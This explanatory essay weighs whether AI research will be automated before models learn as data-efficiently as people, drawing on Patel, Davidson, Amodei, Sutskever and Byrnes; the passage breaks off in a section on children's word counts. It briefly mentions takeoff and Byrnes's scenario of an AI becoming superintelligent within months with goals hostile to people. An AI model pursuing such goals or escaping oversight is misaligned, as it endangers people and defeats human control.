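# Will AI research be automated before AI can learn from as little data as people do?

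## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

Large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. They also do a growing share of the research used to build their successors. In June 2026 Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster and essayist who interviews AI researchers, published *The data black hole at the center of AI*. In it he asked whether AIs that cannot learn from as little data as people do can still “solve the remaining research problems” that keep them from learning the way people do.

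The question comes from a plan that Patel attributes to the leading AI companies, which want to automate both office work and AI research. Inefficient learning matters little for routine office tasks, because a company pays for the training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. A model can therefore be profitable even if it needed a thousand times as much practice as a human trainee. Other jobs involve problems every day that resemble little in the training data. For those jobs, according to Patel, the companies intend to automate AI research first and have the automated researchers work out how to learn from less data. But AI research may itself be full of unfamiliar problems, in which case the automated researchers would need to be able to learn from little data before they had worked out how to do it.

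### How a language model learns

A language model is a computer program with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. It takes in text as tokens, units that average about three quarters of an English word, and gives a probability for each token that might come next. Training changes the parameters to improve these predictions.

Pretraining comes first and uses the broadest data. Developers run trillions of tokens of web pages, books, code and other data through the model, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The model learns grammar, facts and programming without being explicitly taught them, because they help it predict the next token.

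In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, something scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make the better attempts more likely. For a coding exercise, the score can simply be whether the program passes its tests. Patel sees this as a way of manufacturing data, in which computers produce many attempts, the test selects the good ones, and the model learns to predict those much as it learned to predict web text. One exercise can take hundreds or thousands of attempts, where a student might do it once or twice. Training can't improve a model that never succeeds, so developers pay human experts for demonstrations until the model gets at least some attempts right.

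In-context learning is learning from the material in a model's context, such as a manual or the earlier part of a conversation, without changing the model's parameters. The model can use what it has learned for as long as that material stays in the context. *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* reproduces an example Patel gave in 2025. When he drafted essays with a model, its suggestions for the first few paragraphs were bad, so he rewrote them himself. The model then began to pick up his style, but it had lost it by the end of the session.

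### Three quantities under one name

Sample efficiency, or data efficiency, is how little real-world data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. The essay *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* calls the term “probably a crude label for a complex tangle of capabilities”. People use it for at least three different amounts of data, and learning a new programming language can illustrate all three.

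If the learner starts with nothing, everything it learns from counts as data. For a person who learns Python, that includes hearing speech from birth, learning to read, picking up arithmetic and taking a programming course. For a model, it includes all of pretraining and any later training. Comparisons between a childhood and a training run count data this way, and Patel puts the gap in words at close to a million to one.

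A programmer who already knows Python can learn Rust with a book, some exercises and a few weeks of practice. For a trained model, the comparable measure is how much extra code and how many demonstrations and scored exercises developers must supply before it writes Rust as well as Python. Patel thinks this data requirement is harder to explain away because the model no longer starts from zero. He argues that even after pretraining, AIs need a hundred professors to learn one more language, while an educated person does not.

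Or suppose an employer has invented a programming language that appears nowhere on the internet, and provides a forty-page manual and two sample programs. The measure is then how many pages, examples and corrections the learner needs before it can write usable code. A person who has learned the language still knows most of it the next morning, but a model that has only read the manual in its context has to start again in the next session, unless somebody trains it further or saves notes for it.

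These amounts can differ greatly for the same learner. In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Tom Davidson describes in-context learning as already much more sample-efficient than training from scratch, though with some big weaknesses. A model may need trillions of tokens of initial training but only two examples to pick up a new task afterward. Two examples are enough because of the earlier training, just as the programmer's few weeks with Rust build on twenty years of speech and schooling.

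For automating AI research, the amount of data needed to train a model from scratch may matter least, since a company can train the model once and copy it. Researchers spend much of their time on things nobody has written up yet, so a harder test is how much material a trained model needs before it can make good use of a technique that did not exist last month.

Davidson's usage is wider than Patel's in one respect and narrower in another. He includes weak generalisation, meaning that what a model learns transfers poorly to new situations, on the grounds that both weaknesses show up wherever data is scarce. But he counts only real-world data. If a model reads the forty-page manual, writes itself a million practice problems and trains on those, he still counts only forty pages. Patel treats the mass of practice attempts as part of the gap. So two people who agree on all the facts of a training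 run can disagree about how much data it needed. Davidson's count suits the question about research better, because practice that a model makes up inside a data centre requires computation but no new text.

### Data efficiency and compute efficiency

Compute efficiency is how little computation a system needs to reach a given level of skill. People easily confuse it with sample efficiency because in an ordinary training run, more data means more computation. The computation grows roughly with the size of the model times the number of tokens it processes.

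A model can learn from less text by rereading it, but this can take more computation. In a hypothetical example, one model reaches a certain level after a single pass through 100 billion tokens of text. Another model of the same size reaches that level after four passes through only 40 billion tokens. The second model needed 60 per cent less text but processed 160 billion tokens in total, which took 60 per cent more computation. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether text or computation is scarce. Researchers estimate the actual trade-off with scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to predict a model's error from its size and the amount of its training data.

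Compute efficiency can also improve by itself. Sparse attention, a change to the standard design of language models, has the model compare each token with only some of the earlier ones. Processing the same text then takes less compute, but the model still has to process all of it.

Better filtering of the training text is a less clear case. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared model designs and public text collections since 2019 and found that the collections explained more of the improvement than the designs did. The 2019 collection, OpenWebText, held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. Later collections start from scrapes of the whole internet, and some use a classifier to predict which pages will help a model most. A model trained only on the best pages performs better with the same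 amount of computation, but the filtering doesn't make it better at learning, and finding those pages required scraping the whole internet.

This matters because forecasts of self-accelerating AI research, including Davidson's, extrapolate past gains in software, which researchers usually measure as reductions in compute. Davidson describes software progress as getting the same capabilities from less compute and less data. But he also says it is unclear how much the sample efficiency of training has risen over time, and Patel doubts that it has risen much in the last few years. A long record of falling compute requirements is therefore weak evidence that models are getting closer to learning from as little data as people do. A method that learned from as little text as a child does would also not necessarily bring automated research any nearer. It might need so much compute per word that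 a company could get an equally good AI researcher just as soon by training on far more data.

### Automated research, parity and takeoff

"Automation" of AI research can be defined broadly or narrowly. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology in July 2025, uses the word for any use of AI that speeds up AI research. By that standard, automation is well under way. The report divides the work into tasks typical of research scientists, such as forming hypotheses and deciding which ideas deserve computing time, and tasks typical of research engineers, such as writing code, monitoring training runs and fixing bugs. At the time of the workshop, AI seemed to help most with the engineering tasks.

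In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) divide the same work into successive stages: coming up with ideas and choosing among them, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. AI can supply only hypotheses, or teams of AI systems can carry out every stage. Chan and colleagues also point out that current benchmarks mostly test software engineering and seldom test how well AI generates and chooses ideas, so a system can score high without being tested on the scientist's half of the job.

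Patel's question is about the far end of this range, fully automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of AI researchers without people, from coming up with ideas to running experiments and drawing conclusions. Toner and colleagues note that OpenAI aims to build a “true automated AI researcher” by March 2028.

Davidson uses a milestone that is easier to define, AI-human parity. A company reaches it when its AIs alone would make roughly as much research progress as its human researchers would with no AI more recent than 2020. That cutoff rules out modern coding assistants for the human researchers. The comparison is hypothetical, and a company at parity would still use both people and AIs. Davidson guesses that together they might then achieve ten times what the people could alone, because their strengths are complementary. He therefore expects software progress to start speeding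 up significantly at about this point.

Parity is defined by research output, so AI could reach it without learning from as little data as people do. A vast number of fast copies with broad knowledge could match the output of a company's research staff even if each copy needed more data than a person to learn something new. The dispute is over whether AI will reach parity this way.

Automating AI research might lead to what the early computer scientist I. J. Good called an “intelligence explosion”. He wrote in 1964 that the first machine smarter than people would set one off. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion* describes the modern version, in which AI that can handle the entire development cycle quickly builds better AI, which builds better AI again. In a software intelligence explosion, progress gets faster and faster from better software alone,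 while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. It would therefore not depend on better chips, which sceptics often say could not arrive fast enough to keep an intelligence explosion going.

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* uses “software” broadly, to include training algorithms, improvements made after the main training, ways of using more computation while a model runs, and synthetic data. A method of learning from less data would also count. Whether software progress speeds up or peters out depends on the returns parameter r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

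Takeoff is the transition from AI that matches people at AI research to AI that far surpasses them, and the word also refers to the speed of that transition. Naam's sceptical essay *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) reports that belief in a "fast takeoff" is widespread among AI researchers, entrepreneurs and people who work on AI safety. Dates for takeoff are hard to compare because people have different milestones in mind, as Mowshowitz complains in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026). Two of the milestones he discusses come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. One is a superhuman AI researcher, which can take over AI research and perhaps not much else. The other is an AI that outperforms top experts and could automate all white-collar work. Davidson's parity is a lower bar than either.

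### Three answers

One answer to Patel's question is that AI will take over AI research first and learn like a person afterwards. Davidson expects AI at parity to be much weaker than people at learning from little data, and to make up for it with numbers, speed and knowledge. One of its jobs would then be to find a better way to learn. He is less sure of this order if parity is a decade away and some new kind of AI arrives in the meantime. Patel now gives much the same answer. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AIs to match the best human AI researchers in a couple of years, and possibly in months. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, still holds that models lack basic learning capabilities and do worse than people at almost everything, but he thinks AI research is an exception, or soon will be.

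Less than a year earlier, he had argued the opposite, that human-like learning has to come first. In *Thoughts on AI progress* (2025), he compared the companies' plan to the old joke about the business that loses money on every sale and hopes to make it up in volume. People have worked on the algorithm behind general intelligence for most of a century, and he could not see how an automated researcher without a child's learning abilities would find it, however many copies ran at once.

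Others reject the question's comparison between people and models. They argue that evolution did the equivalent of pretraining before any child was born, that the senses supply a great deal of data that a word count leaves out, or that today's models are still smaller than a brain and will need less data as they grow. Patel sets out all three objections in order to rebut them. If they are right, how much data current models need is little guide to how well they learn, and there may be no missing ability for automated researchers to discover. Someone who accepts these objections can readily expect AI to take over AI research soon. The objections are much harder to reconcile with Patel's argument of December 2025, which depends on there being a real difference in how well people and models learn.

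## The case that AI research will be automated first

People who expect AI research to be automated first mostly accept that models need far more data than people do, but think companies can build automated researchers anyway. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, took this position in an interview with Patel in early 2026, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He called the gap in sample efficiency "a genuine puzzle" and guessed that it "probably doesn't matter".

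The full argument has four premises, which Davidson, Patel and the AI companies supply between them:

1. A company pays to teach a model a skill once, and every copy of the model can then use it, so the company can afford very wasteful training.
2. AI research offers unusually large amounts of text, code and automatically scored practice, and AI companies own the workplace where they test the AI.
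3. AI has uneven abilities, so it can match the output of human researchers through numbers, speed and knowledge while still learning less efficiently.
4. Learning from as little data as people do is itself a research problem, and the automated researchers can work on it.

If premises 1 to 3 hold, automated research can come before human-like learning. Premise 4 is about how AI would get human-like learning afterwards.

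### Paying for the training once

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel imagines a person who has to read all the public code on GitHub before becoming a competent programmer. Training this person would make no sense, because they would reach retirement age early in the course and could only work on one project at a time. But a company can train a model on the same code and then run as many copies as its chips allow.

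Training an AI can cost far more than training a person and still cost less per use, if the AI is used often enough. OpenAI reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models as training examples, according to Forethought. The other figures here are invented for illustration. If 100 bankers work 1,000 hours each, they cost $15 million, and another $85 million of computation for practice brings the total to $100 million. A human trainee who needs 400 hours of instruction at $150 an hour costs $60,000, so the AI's training is about 1,700 times as expensive. The trainee might build 20,000 financial models in a career, at a training cost of $3 each. If customers use the AI's skill in a billion sessions, its training costs 10 cents per session. Its training cost per session falls below the trainee's $3 per model after about 33 million sessions.

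A skill that only AI researchers need would get much less use. If a company spends the same $100 million on it and uses it in a million sessions, the training costs $100 a session. That is still less than the $600 that four hours of a researcher's time would cost at the same hourly rate. With only 10,000 sessions, the training costs $10,000 a session, and the company should leave the work to people. Wasteful training therefore makes sense for things researchers do constantly, such as debugging training runs, but not for a technique that becomes obsolete within weeks.

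Amodei doesn't expect models to need separate training for every skill. He compares reinforcement learning today with pretraining in the late 2010s. GPT-1, an early OpenAI model, learned from a narrow collection of mostly literary text and did poorly on other kinds. Its successor, GPT-2, learned from a much wider range of web pages and began to handle tasks it had never seen. If reinforcement learning on a wide range of tasks has the same effect, each new skill will need less training. The evidence so far is mixed. Amodei reports substantial transfer from tasks with checkable answers to tasks without them, while Davidson describes the transfer from reinforcement learning as still fairly limited.

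### A field with its own supply of practice

Davidson expects models to reach parity with the help of millions of posts explaining today's machine learning, billions of lines of code, and many practice environments, which are simulated tasks with built-in scoring. Programmers have published much more of their work than people in most other professions, and developers can turn existing software into exercises by asking a model to rebuild it.

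AI companies can also see exactly where the AI falls short, because they want it to do their own job. If a model designs poor experiments, the company can study those experiments, have AI write better examples and tests, and ask its own researchers to correct them. By contrast, the company would need data from accounting firms to automate accountancy, and those firms may refuse to share it. Davidson notes that promising never to train on a customer's data currently helps win business. The July 2026 Transformer article *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports similar reasoning among people who expect fast progress. They argue that computers can check code and that the experts work in the same building.

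Software has another advantage, which is that a model can learn about a project by reading its code. Patel's video editors spend months learning what he and his audience like, and he can't teach a model in the same way. When he asked Amodei about learning on the job, Amodei replied that few people at Anthropic complain that Claude is unfamiliar with their code. Patel suggested that this was because a codebase works as an external memory. Amodei agreed that a model can read the code into its context and learn what might take a new employee six months. AI research probably falls somewhere between programming and video editing. Experiments leave code and results behind, but the reasons a team dropped an idea may not be written down.

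Automatic scoring also covers only part of the job. A computer can measure whether a change makes a training program run faster, and *When AI builds itself* describes an exercise of this kind that Anthropic gives every new model. No such test shows whether an experiment was worth running. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) writes that current training methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than ones that are hard to measure. Davidson likewise sees abundant data on coding but much less on research taste, the judgement researchers use to choose among ideas. The second premise is therefore much stronger for the engineering side of AI research than for the scientific side.

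### Matching people with uneven abilities

Davidson expects AIs to match a company's staff before they can learn from as little data as people do, because AI's abilities are uneven. When AIs first reach that point, they will probably be much better than the staff at some parts of the work and much worse at others, and learning from little data is already a weak point. Situational Awareness' *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, an earlier statement of the argument from numbers, describes a scenario in which a leading company goes from a few hundred researchers to more than 100,000 times as many, all working on better algorithms day and night.

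One objection is that some parts of AI research have very little data, so AI would need to learn from as little data as a person does to do them. Davidson replies that people would in practice keep doing those parts. AIs working alone could do them by constantly checking and testing, and by using huge amounts of computation to think. This would slow them down badly, but they could make up the time on other parts of the research.

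Whether AIs could make up enough time on familiar work depends on how slow they are at unfamiliar work. Suppose, again with invented figures, that human researchers spend 90 per cent of a project on familiar work and 10 per cent on unfamiliar work. If AIs do the familiar part 20 times as fast but take three times as long over the rest, the project takes them 0.9/20 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.345 of the time it takes people, or about a third. If the unfamiliar part takes them ten times as long instead, the project takes them 1.045 times as long as it takes people, and they would only match people even if they did the familiar part instantly.

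Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks that little AI research requires radically new ideas. In *Import AI 455*, published in May 2026, he described most AI progress as a cycle in which researchers enlarge a system that works, see what breaks, fix it and enlarge it again. Ideas such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, come along only occasionally. Anthropic's essay makes the same argument and uses the same Edison remark about inspiration and perspiration. Clark co-wrote that essay, so it is not independent support for his claim.

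New ideas can be essential even if they are rare. Davidson measures parity over the amount of progress made in an average year from 2020 to 2025, because AIs might start faster than people and then get stuck. A large workforce of AIs that was good at routine improvements but not at finding new ideas could reach parity by this measure and still run out of things to improve a few years later.

### Leaving the learning problem to the AIs

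People show that it is possible to learn from little data. Davidson sees four ways automated researchers could give AI this ability: better training algorithms, better in-context learning, practice material written by AI, and a search for an entirely new approach. He is unsure whether better training algorithms alone would bring AI to the human level, but he expects some combination of the four to work.

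Davidson also argues that a learning method discovered inside a data centre would work outside it. Sceptics often point out that trained models cope badly with unfamiliar tasks, but Davidson replies that learning methods transfer much better than trained models do. For example, a network trained to play chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing system, learned both games with the same method. Automated researchers could develop a method on coding and mathematics, then test it on specialised accounting software or a video game.

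One commenter on Patel's essay called the companies' plan circular, because it relies on systems without human-like learning to discover human-like learning. Another replied that this would be an expensive search but not a contradiction. The second commenter is right about the logic, since a programmer can write a chess program that plays better than the programmer does. Finding the method might still take some insight that current models lack. But automated researchers could at least measure their progress by giving a new method a small, fixed amount of data about an unfamiliar task and scoring what it learned.

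Amodei thinks the companies may not need to solve this problem first. He told Patel that pretraining, reinforcement learning and in-context learning might be enough to produce a “country of geniuses in a data center”, his phrase for very large numbers of extremely capable AIs. He wasn't certain of this, and said Anthropic was also working on models that learn on the job. He gave roughly even odds that such AIs would exist within one to three years.

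### The companies' plans and dates

OpenAI has the most specific timetable. The Information reported in 2025 that Pachocki had said on a livestream that the company was aiming for AI at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and systems that can do more advanced AI research by March 2028. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met the first goal and was making strong progress towards the second. It defined a research intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't require the system to work alone. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) gives a later figure from OpenAI, that 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour tasks were completed without help.

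The March 2028 goal also falls short of fully automated research as Patel's question defines it. OpenAI describes an automated researcher that works under human supervision, and its staff still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. The company has nevertheless organised its work around this goal. Pachocki writes that it could make its models better at mathematics research but has given priority to AI that improves AI. OpenAI might also delay the project deliberately. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Pachocki called for voluntary slowdowns and mandatory safety rules when the company published its progress.

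Anthropic's essay gives no date for AI that builds and trains its own successors, and its timeline lists this stage as “20XX?”. The company thinks it is probably heading for a future in which AI does most of the development work while people choose the directions, with fully autonomous improvement a further possibility. More computation and data might never produce good research judgement, in which case progress would depend on a new idea, but the company considers this unlikely.

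Clark goes further in his own newsletter. He gives a chance of about 60 per cent that a frontier model will be able to train its successor without human involvement by the end of 2028, and 30 per cent for 2027. He bases this mainly on tests of coding, reproducing published research and training small models, and doesn't assume that models will learn from less data. He keeps the 2027 figure at 30 per cent because he thinks research needs some creativity that AI has yet to show in a major way. If it hasn't happened by the end of 2028, he would conclude that current methods have a fundamental deficiency and that people will have to invent something new.

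### Where opponents disagree

Hardly anyone disputes the argument about cost, which Patel himself makes. Critics mostly object to the other three premises.

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, rejects the claim that AI research has enough data. He told Transformer that the work consists of many skills that take real experience to learn, and that much of the necessary knowledge is unwritten or depends on studies nobody has done yet. Some of his examples, such as making chips, fall outside the software research Davidson means, but designing experiments and coordinating dozens of research projects are part of it. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds practice environments for AI companies, adds that companies can't quickly buy more of these environments, because few people have the expertise to design good ones.

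Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has an objection that bears on the third premise. As Patel tentatively paraphrases it, a system with the core of human learning wouldn't need a specially built environment to learn to use a spreadsheet. Models do need one, which suggests that they lack something that more copies and more speed wouldn't supply. Patel rejected the fourth premise in *Thoughts on AI progress*. Reed doubts it too, because he expects automated researchers to be especially weak at inventing new approaches to AI.

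In his essay for Forethought, Davidson concedes to critics of the second premise that data bottlenecks might “significantly delay” the automation of AI research. The delay depends on how well reinforcement learning carries over to tasks that models haven't practised. If it carries over badly, companies may have to record researchers' screens or build exercises for most parts of a large and varied job. Davidson also says he has not focused on this stage, and most of his essay concerns what happens after AI reaches parity. Even with a delay, human-like learning would come first only if people found a way for AI to learn from much less data while companies were still collecting what their automated researchers needed.

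## The case that human-like learning has to come first

People who think AI will have to learn as people do before it can take over research give quite different reasons. Most of them were writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, not AI research in particular. An AI could fall well short of AGI and still be a good AI researcher, so a reason to think AGI is far off may be only a weak reason to think automated AI research is far off.

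### What the practice environments imply

In *Thoughts on AI progress* (December 2025), Patel described a supply chain of firms building practice environments that AI companies buy to teach models to use a web browser or make financial models in Excel. He argued that if models will soon learn on the job as people do, these environments are pointless, because a model could pick up Excel by using it. If models won't, he argued, AGI isn't close. He added that automating an AI researcher doesn't require a consultant's skill with PowerPoint slides, so companies that train models on slides anyway must expect them to go on learning badly.

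That last step is doubtful, because a model that makes good slides earns money now. If a training environment pays for itself in six months, a company should buy it even if it is certain a human-like learner will arrive in two years. Patel himself accepts that it makes sense to train models once on common tools such as browsers.

Patel is more convincing about work that no company can prepare a model for. At a dinner, a biologist told him that she had recently been looking at slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the table said this was a textbook problem that would be easy to train a model for. But the model would need training on how this lab prepares its slides, and then more training for the lab's next small task. Patel thinks human workers are valuable because nobody has to do this for them. He also quotes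 Beren Millidge, who compares the paid demonstrations to earlier expert systems, in which programmers wrote specialists' reasoning into software by hand. Millidge takes the effort involved as a sign that models lack "the critical core of learning".

In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), Patel reported that firms supplying training data were advertising for people to turn old documents into polished Word files, and for lawyers to write realistic securities filings. He said each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write sample answers, marking schemes and explanations of their reasoning. He also cited an estimate that open models were only four months behind the best closed ones. Rivals can copy data by querying a public model, but they can't copy training tricks that way, so he concluded that most of the progress came from data.

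Patel left open whether AIs trained like this could automate AI research, and promised to address the question in a later post. By the November 2026 essay, Patel had decided that they could.

### Learning that stays in the model

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks models' main weakness is how they apply what they have learned. In an interview with Patel (2025), *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this very fundamental. If he is right, buying more data has limited value, because the data mostly improves the skills it covers. Amodei, by contrast, expects reinforcement learning on many tasks to carry over to new ones.

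The two also disagree about continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training ends. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Sutskever agreed with Patel that its absence is a major obstacle. Amodei said in August 2025 that there was some evidence the problem was easier than it seemed, and Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Patel expected companies to release something they called continual learning in 2026, but thought reaching the human level might take another five to ten years. In August 2026 he still wrote about continual learning as a future development.

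Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, argues that a model can't make up for lacking human-like learning by reading and taking notes. In the discussion under *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), he imagines training a language model on text without linear algebra or anything that builds on it, then putting linear algebra textbooks in its context. He predicts that the model could not develop the subject further or answer tricky questions that go beyond the books.

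His reasoning depends on how a language model computes. It produces each token by passing its context through a fixed stack of layers, and each layer can use only what the layers below have worked out. A reader of linear algebra textbooks has to understand matrices before matrix multiplication, and matrix multiplication before eigenvectors. If none of this material is in the model's parameters, Byrnes thinks the chain is too long to work through in one pass. The model can write notes to itself, but writing them doesn't change its parameters, so the notes make no more sense to it than the textbooks did. A student with the same books would need weeks or months, but she could understand the later ideas because her brain would change as she read.

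One commenter replied that writing things down gets around the limit on layers, because conclusions from the top layers go back in at the bottom as text. Reinforcement learning might teach a model to write explanations it can absorb quickly. The commenter agreed that current models would fail the linear algebra test. Another commenter mentioned work by the AI company Sakana, which trains a second network to turn new information directly into small changes to a model's parameters. Byrnes doesn't count this as the kind of learning he means.

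Nobody has run the linear algebra experiment, and Byrnes's evidence is indirect. Companies spend billions of dollars a year on pretraining data, and models are more likely to fail in unusual private codebases. Both facts also fit the milder view that models can learn new concepts from context, but do it poorly.

Patel's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (2026) gives the example of a student who has never played the saxophone, has one session, and writes notes for the next student, who has never played either, and so on down the line. However long the line, no notes would let the last student play well at the first attempt. This comparison slightly understates how much notes can convey, since researchers pass on much of what they know in papers and code. The linear algebra example is harder to dismiss, because people normally pass that subject on through textbooks.

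Byrnes also denies that people learn faster only because they start with more experience. He says that no existing general-purpose learning algorithm could learn to drive like a person from the equivalent of 18 years of videos, books and virtual worlds, followed by 30 hours of driving practice. If one could, he argues, self-driving companies would have used this approach, which is much easier than their own. He concludes that the brain runs a kind of learning algorithm that nobody has built. One critic replied that a model with this ability might be too big for a car's computer.

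Richard Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed think it is a mistake to separate learning from use at all. They have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build AI that keeps learning from its own experience. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a podcast episode with both of them, introduces their "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is far more complex than any AI or simulator. On this view, whatever an AI has learned is only an approximation that it has to keep correcting. For the same reason, they call synthetic data "a big mistake".

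In AI research, this would mean that a model trained in spring falls behind as its company adopts new methods over the summer. Notes and regular retraining would partly make up for this. The objection to simulators is also weaker in AI research than in other fields, because a small training run is real machine learning. Its results may not hold for a large model, but that is a narrower problem than simulating a hospital or a law firm. Sutton is optimistic that people can build a system that keeps learning. He says that catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it trains on new ones, is "totally curable".

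### Scarce data at the frontier

Together, these points support the argument that an AI that learns poorly from scarce data would be worst at the part of research that is new. Researchers look for results that nobody has found yet, so no training data can contain them. Suppose a team has invented a new training method, tried it in six small runs with mixed results, and now has to decide whether to use it in the company's next large model. No textbook covers the method, and no earlier project is quite like this one. An experienced researcher can learn a good deal from six results, but a model that needs thousands of scored attempts to become good at something can't have thousands of large training runs.

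Running more copies of the model might not help. All the copies have the same training, so they are likely to make the same mistakes, and they have to share the same chips for their experiments. Paying for practice material would help little if researchers had moved on to another method by the time it was ready.

Human researchers often guess wrong in this situation too. The argument only requires that they learn more from each result than the AI does, and that the AI can't make up the difference by getting more results.

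### Cheap experiments and old ideas

AIs can often generate new data by running more experiments. Suppose a person needs 10 experiments to get a method working and an AI needs 1,000. If each experiment costs $50, the AI spends $50,000 instead of $500, which a large AI company can easily afford. If each costs $5 million, the AI spends $5 billion instead of $50 million, and the company should employ the person. The scarce-data argument is therefore strong only where small, automatically scored experiments can't answer the research question.

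Patel now believes they can settle a great deal. In his reply to critics of the November essay, he points out that a pretrained model's error on text it hasn't seen is easy to measure and is also what researchers are trying to reduce. To measure learning ability, he suggests testing how fast an AI masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether one trained only on material from before 1700 could work out general relativity. Like Davidson, he expects learning methods to carry over to new fields. Researchers invented the Transformer to improve machine translation, and they developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding problems.

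Cindy Wu, one of the critics Patel was answering, had objected that most of the work of making AGI lies in turning vague goals into measures that an AI can't game. Patel's examples only partly answer this. Error on unseen text is a good measure of pretraining, but a poor guide to whether a model could learn a new job in a week. The video-game test comes closer to measuring that, though a company that worked towards it for long enough might end up with an AI that was good at learning video games and little else. Patel's two success stories are also a biased sample, since methods that did well in small tests and then failed in large models seldom become famous.

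AIs may also need less new data if most advances combine existing ideas, because a model trained on the research literature has already learned those ideas. Patel's example is again the Transformer, introduced in 2017. Many researchers had recognised before then that attention, its core mechanism, could carry information across long sequences, and Douglas has told Patel that someone could have invented the Transformer two years earlier. But even if the necessary ideas were available by then, somebody still had to see that this combination deserved a serious try. Perhaps researchers only lacked persistence, which AIs have plenty of, or perhaps the hard part was choosing among many plausible combinations, and there is little data from which to learn that judgement.

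The commenter who disagreed with Byrnes about notes also doubts that AI research needs anything as deep as learning linear algebra from nothing. Fields such as statistics, deep learning and performance engineering already have well-developed concepts, and the commenter thinks many easy improvements remain that would add little to those concepts. AIs could automate most AI research even if Byrnes is right about the linear algebra experiment.

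AI has produced hundreds of important results in mathematics, including the solution of a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours, and these did much to change Patel's mind. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved the prize problem without those abilities. He expects this kind of problem-solving to be worth even more in AI research, because companies care mainly about whether a method works, whereas mathematicians also want new concepts and theories. However, checking a proof takes very little effort, while the only sure way to test a training method for large models is to train a large model with it. AI's record in mathematics is therefore good evidence about research whose results are easy to test, but weaker evidence about research that requires large training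 runs.

In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) expects models to become superhuman within a few years at the engineering needed to run large numbers of chips together. This would make experiments far easier, but he doesn't think it would make models "dramatically different in nature". If he is right, AIs could reach Davidson's parity by testing variations on known methods and still fail to discover human-like learning. The scarce-data argument is therefore a better reason to doubt that automated researchers would quickly solve the learning problem than to doubt that companies can build them.

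### The same premise, opposite forecasts

Yarrow Bouchard, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that researchers must solve several basic problems before they can build AGI, including data efficiency, generalisation and continual learning. One of Bouchard's examples is DeepMind's MuZero, which can play 57 Atari games but could not play a 58th. Bouchard says that language models have made no progress on any of these problems. That is too strong, because a trained model can pick up some new tasks from two examples in its context. Bouchard considers AGI very unlikely within five to ten years and thinks nobody can sensibly say whether it is 30 or 120 years away.

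Bouchard also rejects the idea that AI could invent AGI, arguing that people would first have to invent an AI that can invent things. But AI has already found proofs that mathematicians had failed to find for decades, so it can invent some things.

Byrnes agrees with Bouchard that current AI lacks something fundamental that nobody yet knows how to supply. Bouchard takes this as a reason to expect a long wait and worry less, but Byrnes worries more because he thinks the missing algorithm might need very little computing power once somebody finds it. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) considers a scenario in which a small team's AI goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within months at most and has goals hostile to people's interests.

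When another writer called the two conclusions nearly opposite, Byrnes replied that they sounded very compatible to him. Both can be true, because an idea that takes decades to find can still have sudden effects. But not knowing how to build something doesn't guarantee a long wait, since somebody could have the idea next year. If people find the algorithm before companies have automated AI research, the automation could follow very quickly, because an AI that learned like a person could learn to do AI research without hundreds of experts to teach it.

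## How many words a child hears and a model reads

Published estimates of how much more language a model needs than a person run from about a thousand times to nearly a million. Patel's figure is at the top of that range. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) gives the lowest estimate, 1,000 to 10,000 times. The estimates differ mostly because they use different models, and only a little because of uncertainty about how much language people hear. All of them compare total amounts of language and don't account for whether the person and the model learned the same things.

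### What the recorders pick up

Counts of the words children hear usually come from small wearable recorders. Between 2006 and 2009, the LENA Research Foundation recorded 329 English-speaking families around Denver with children between two months and four years old. The child wore the recorder all day, and software estimated how many words adults spoke nearby. Families with children over four months old averaged about 12,600 adult words in a 12-hour day, or 1,050 an hour and 4.6 million a year.

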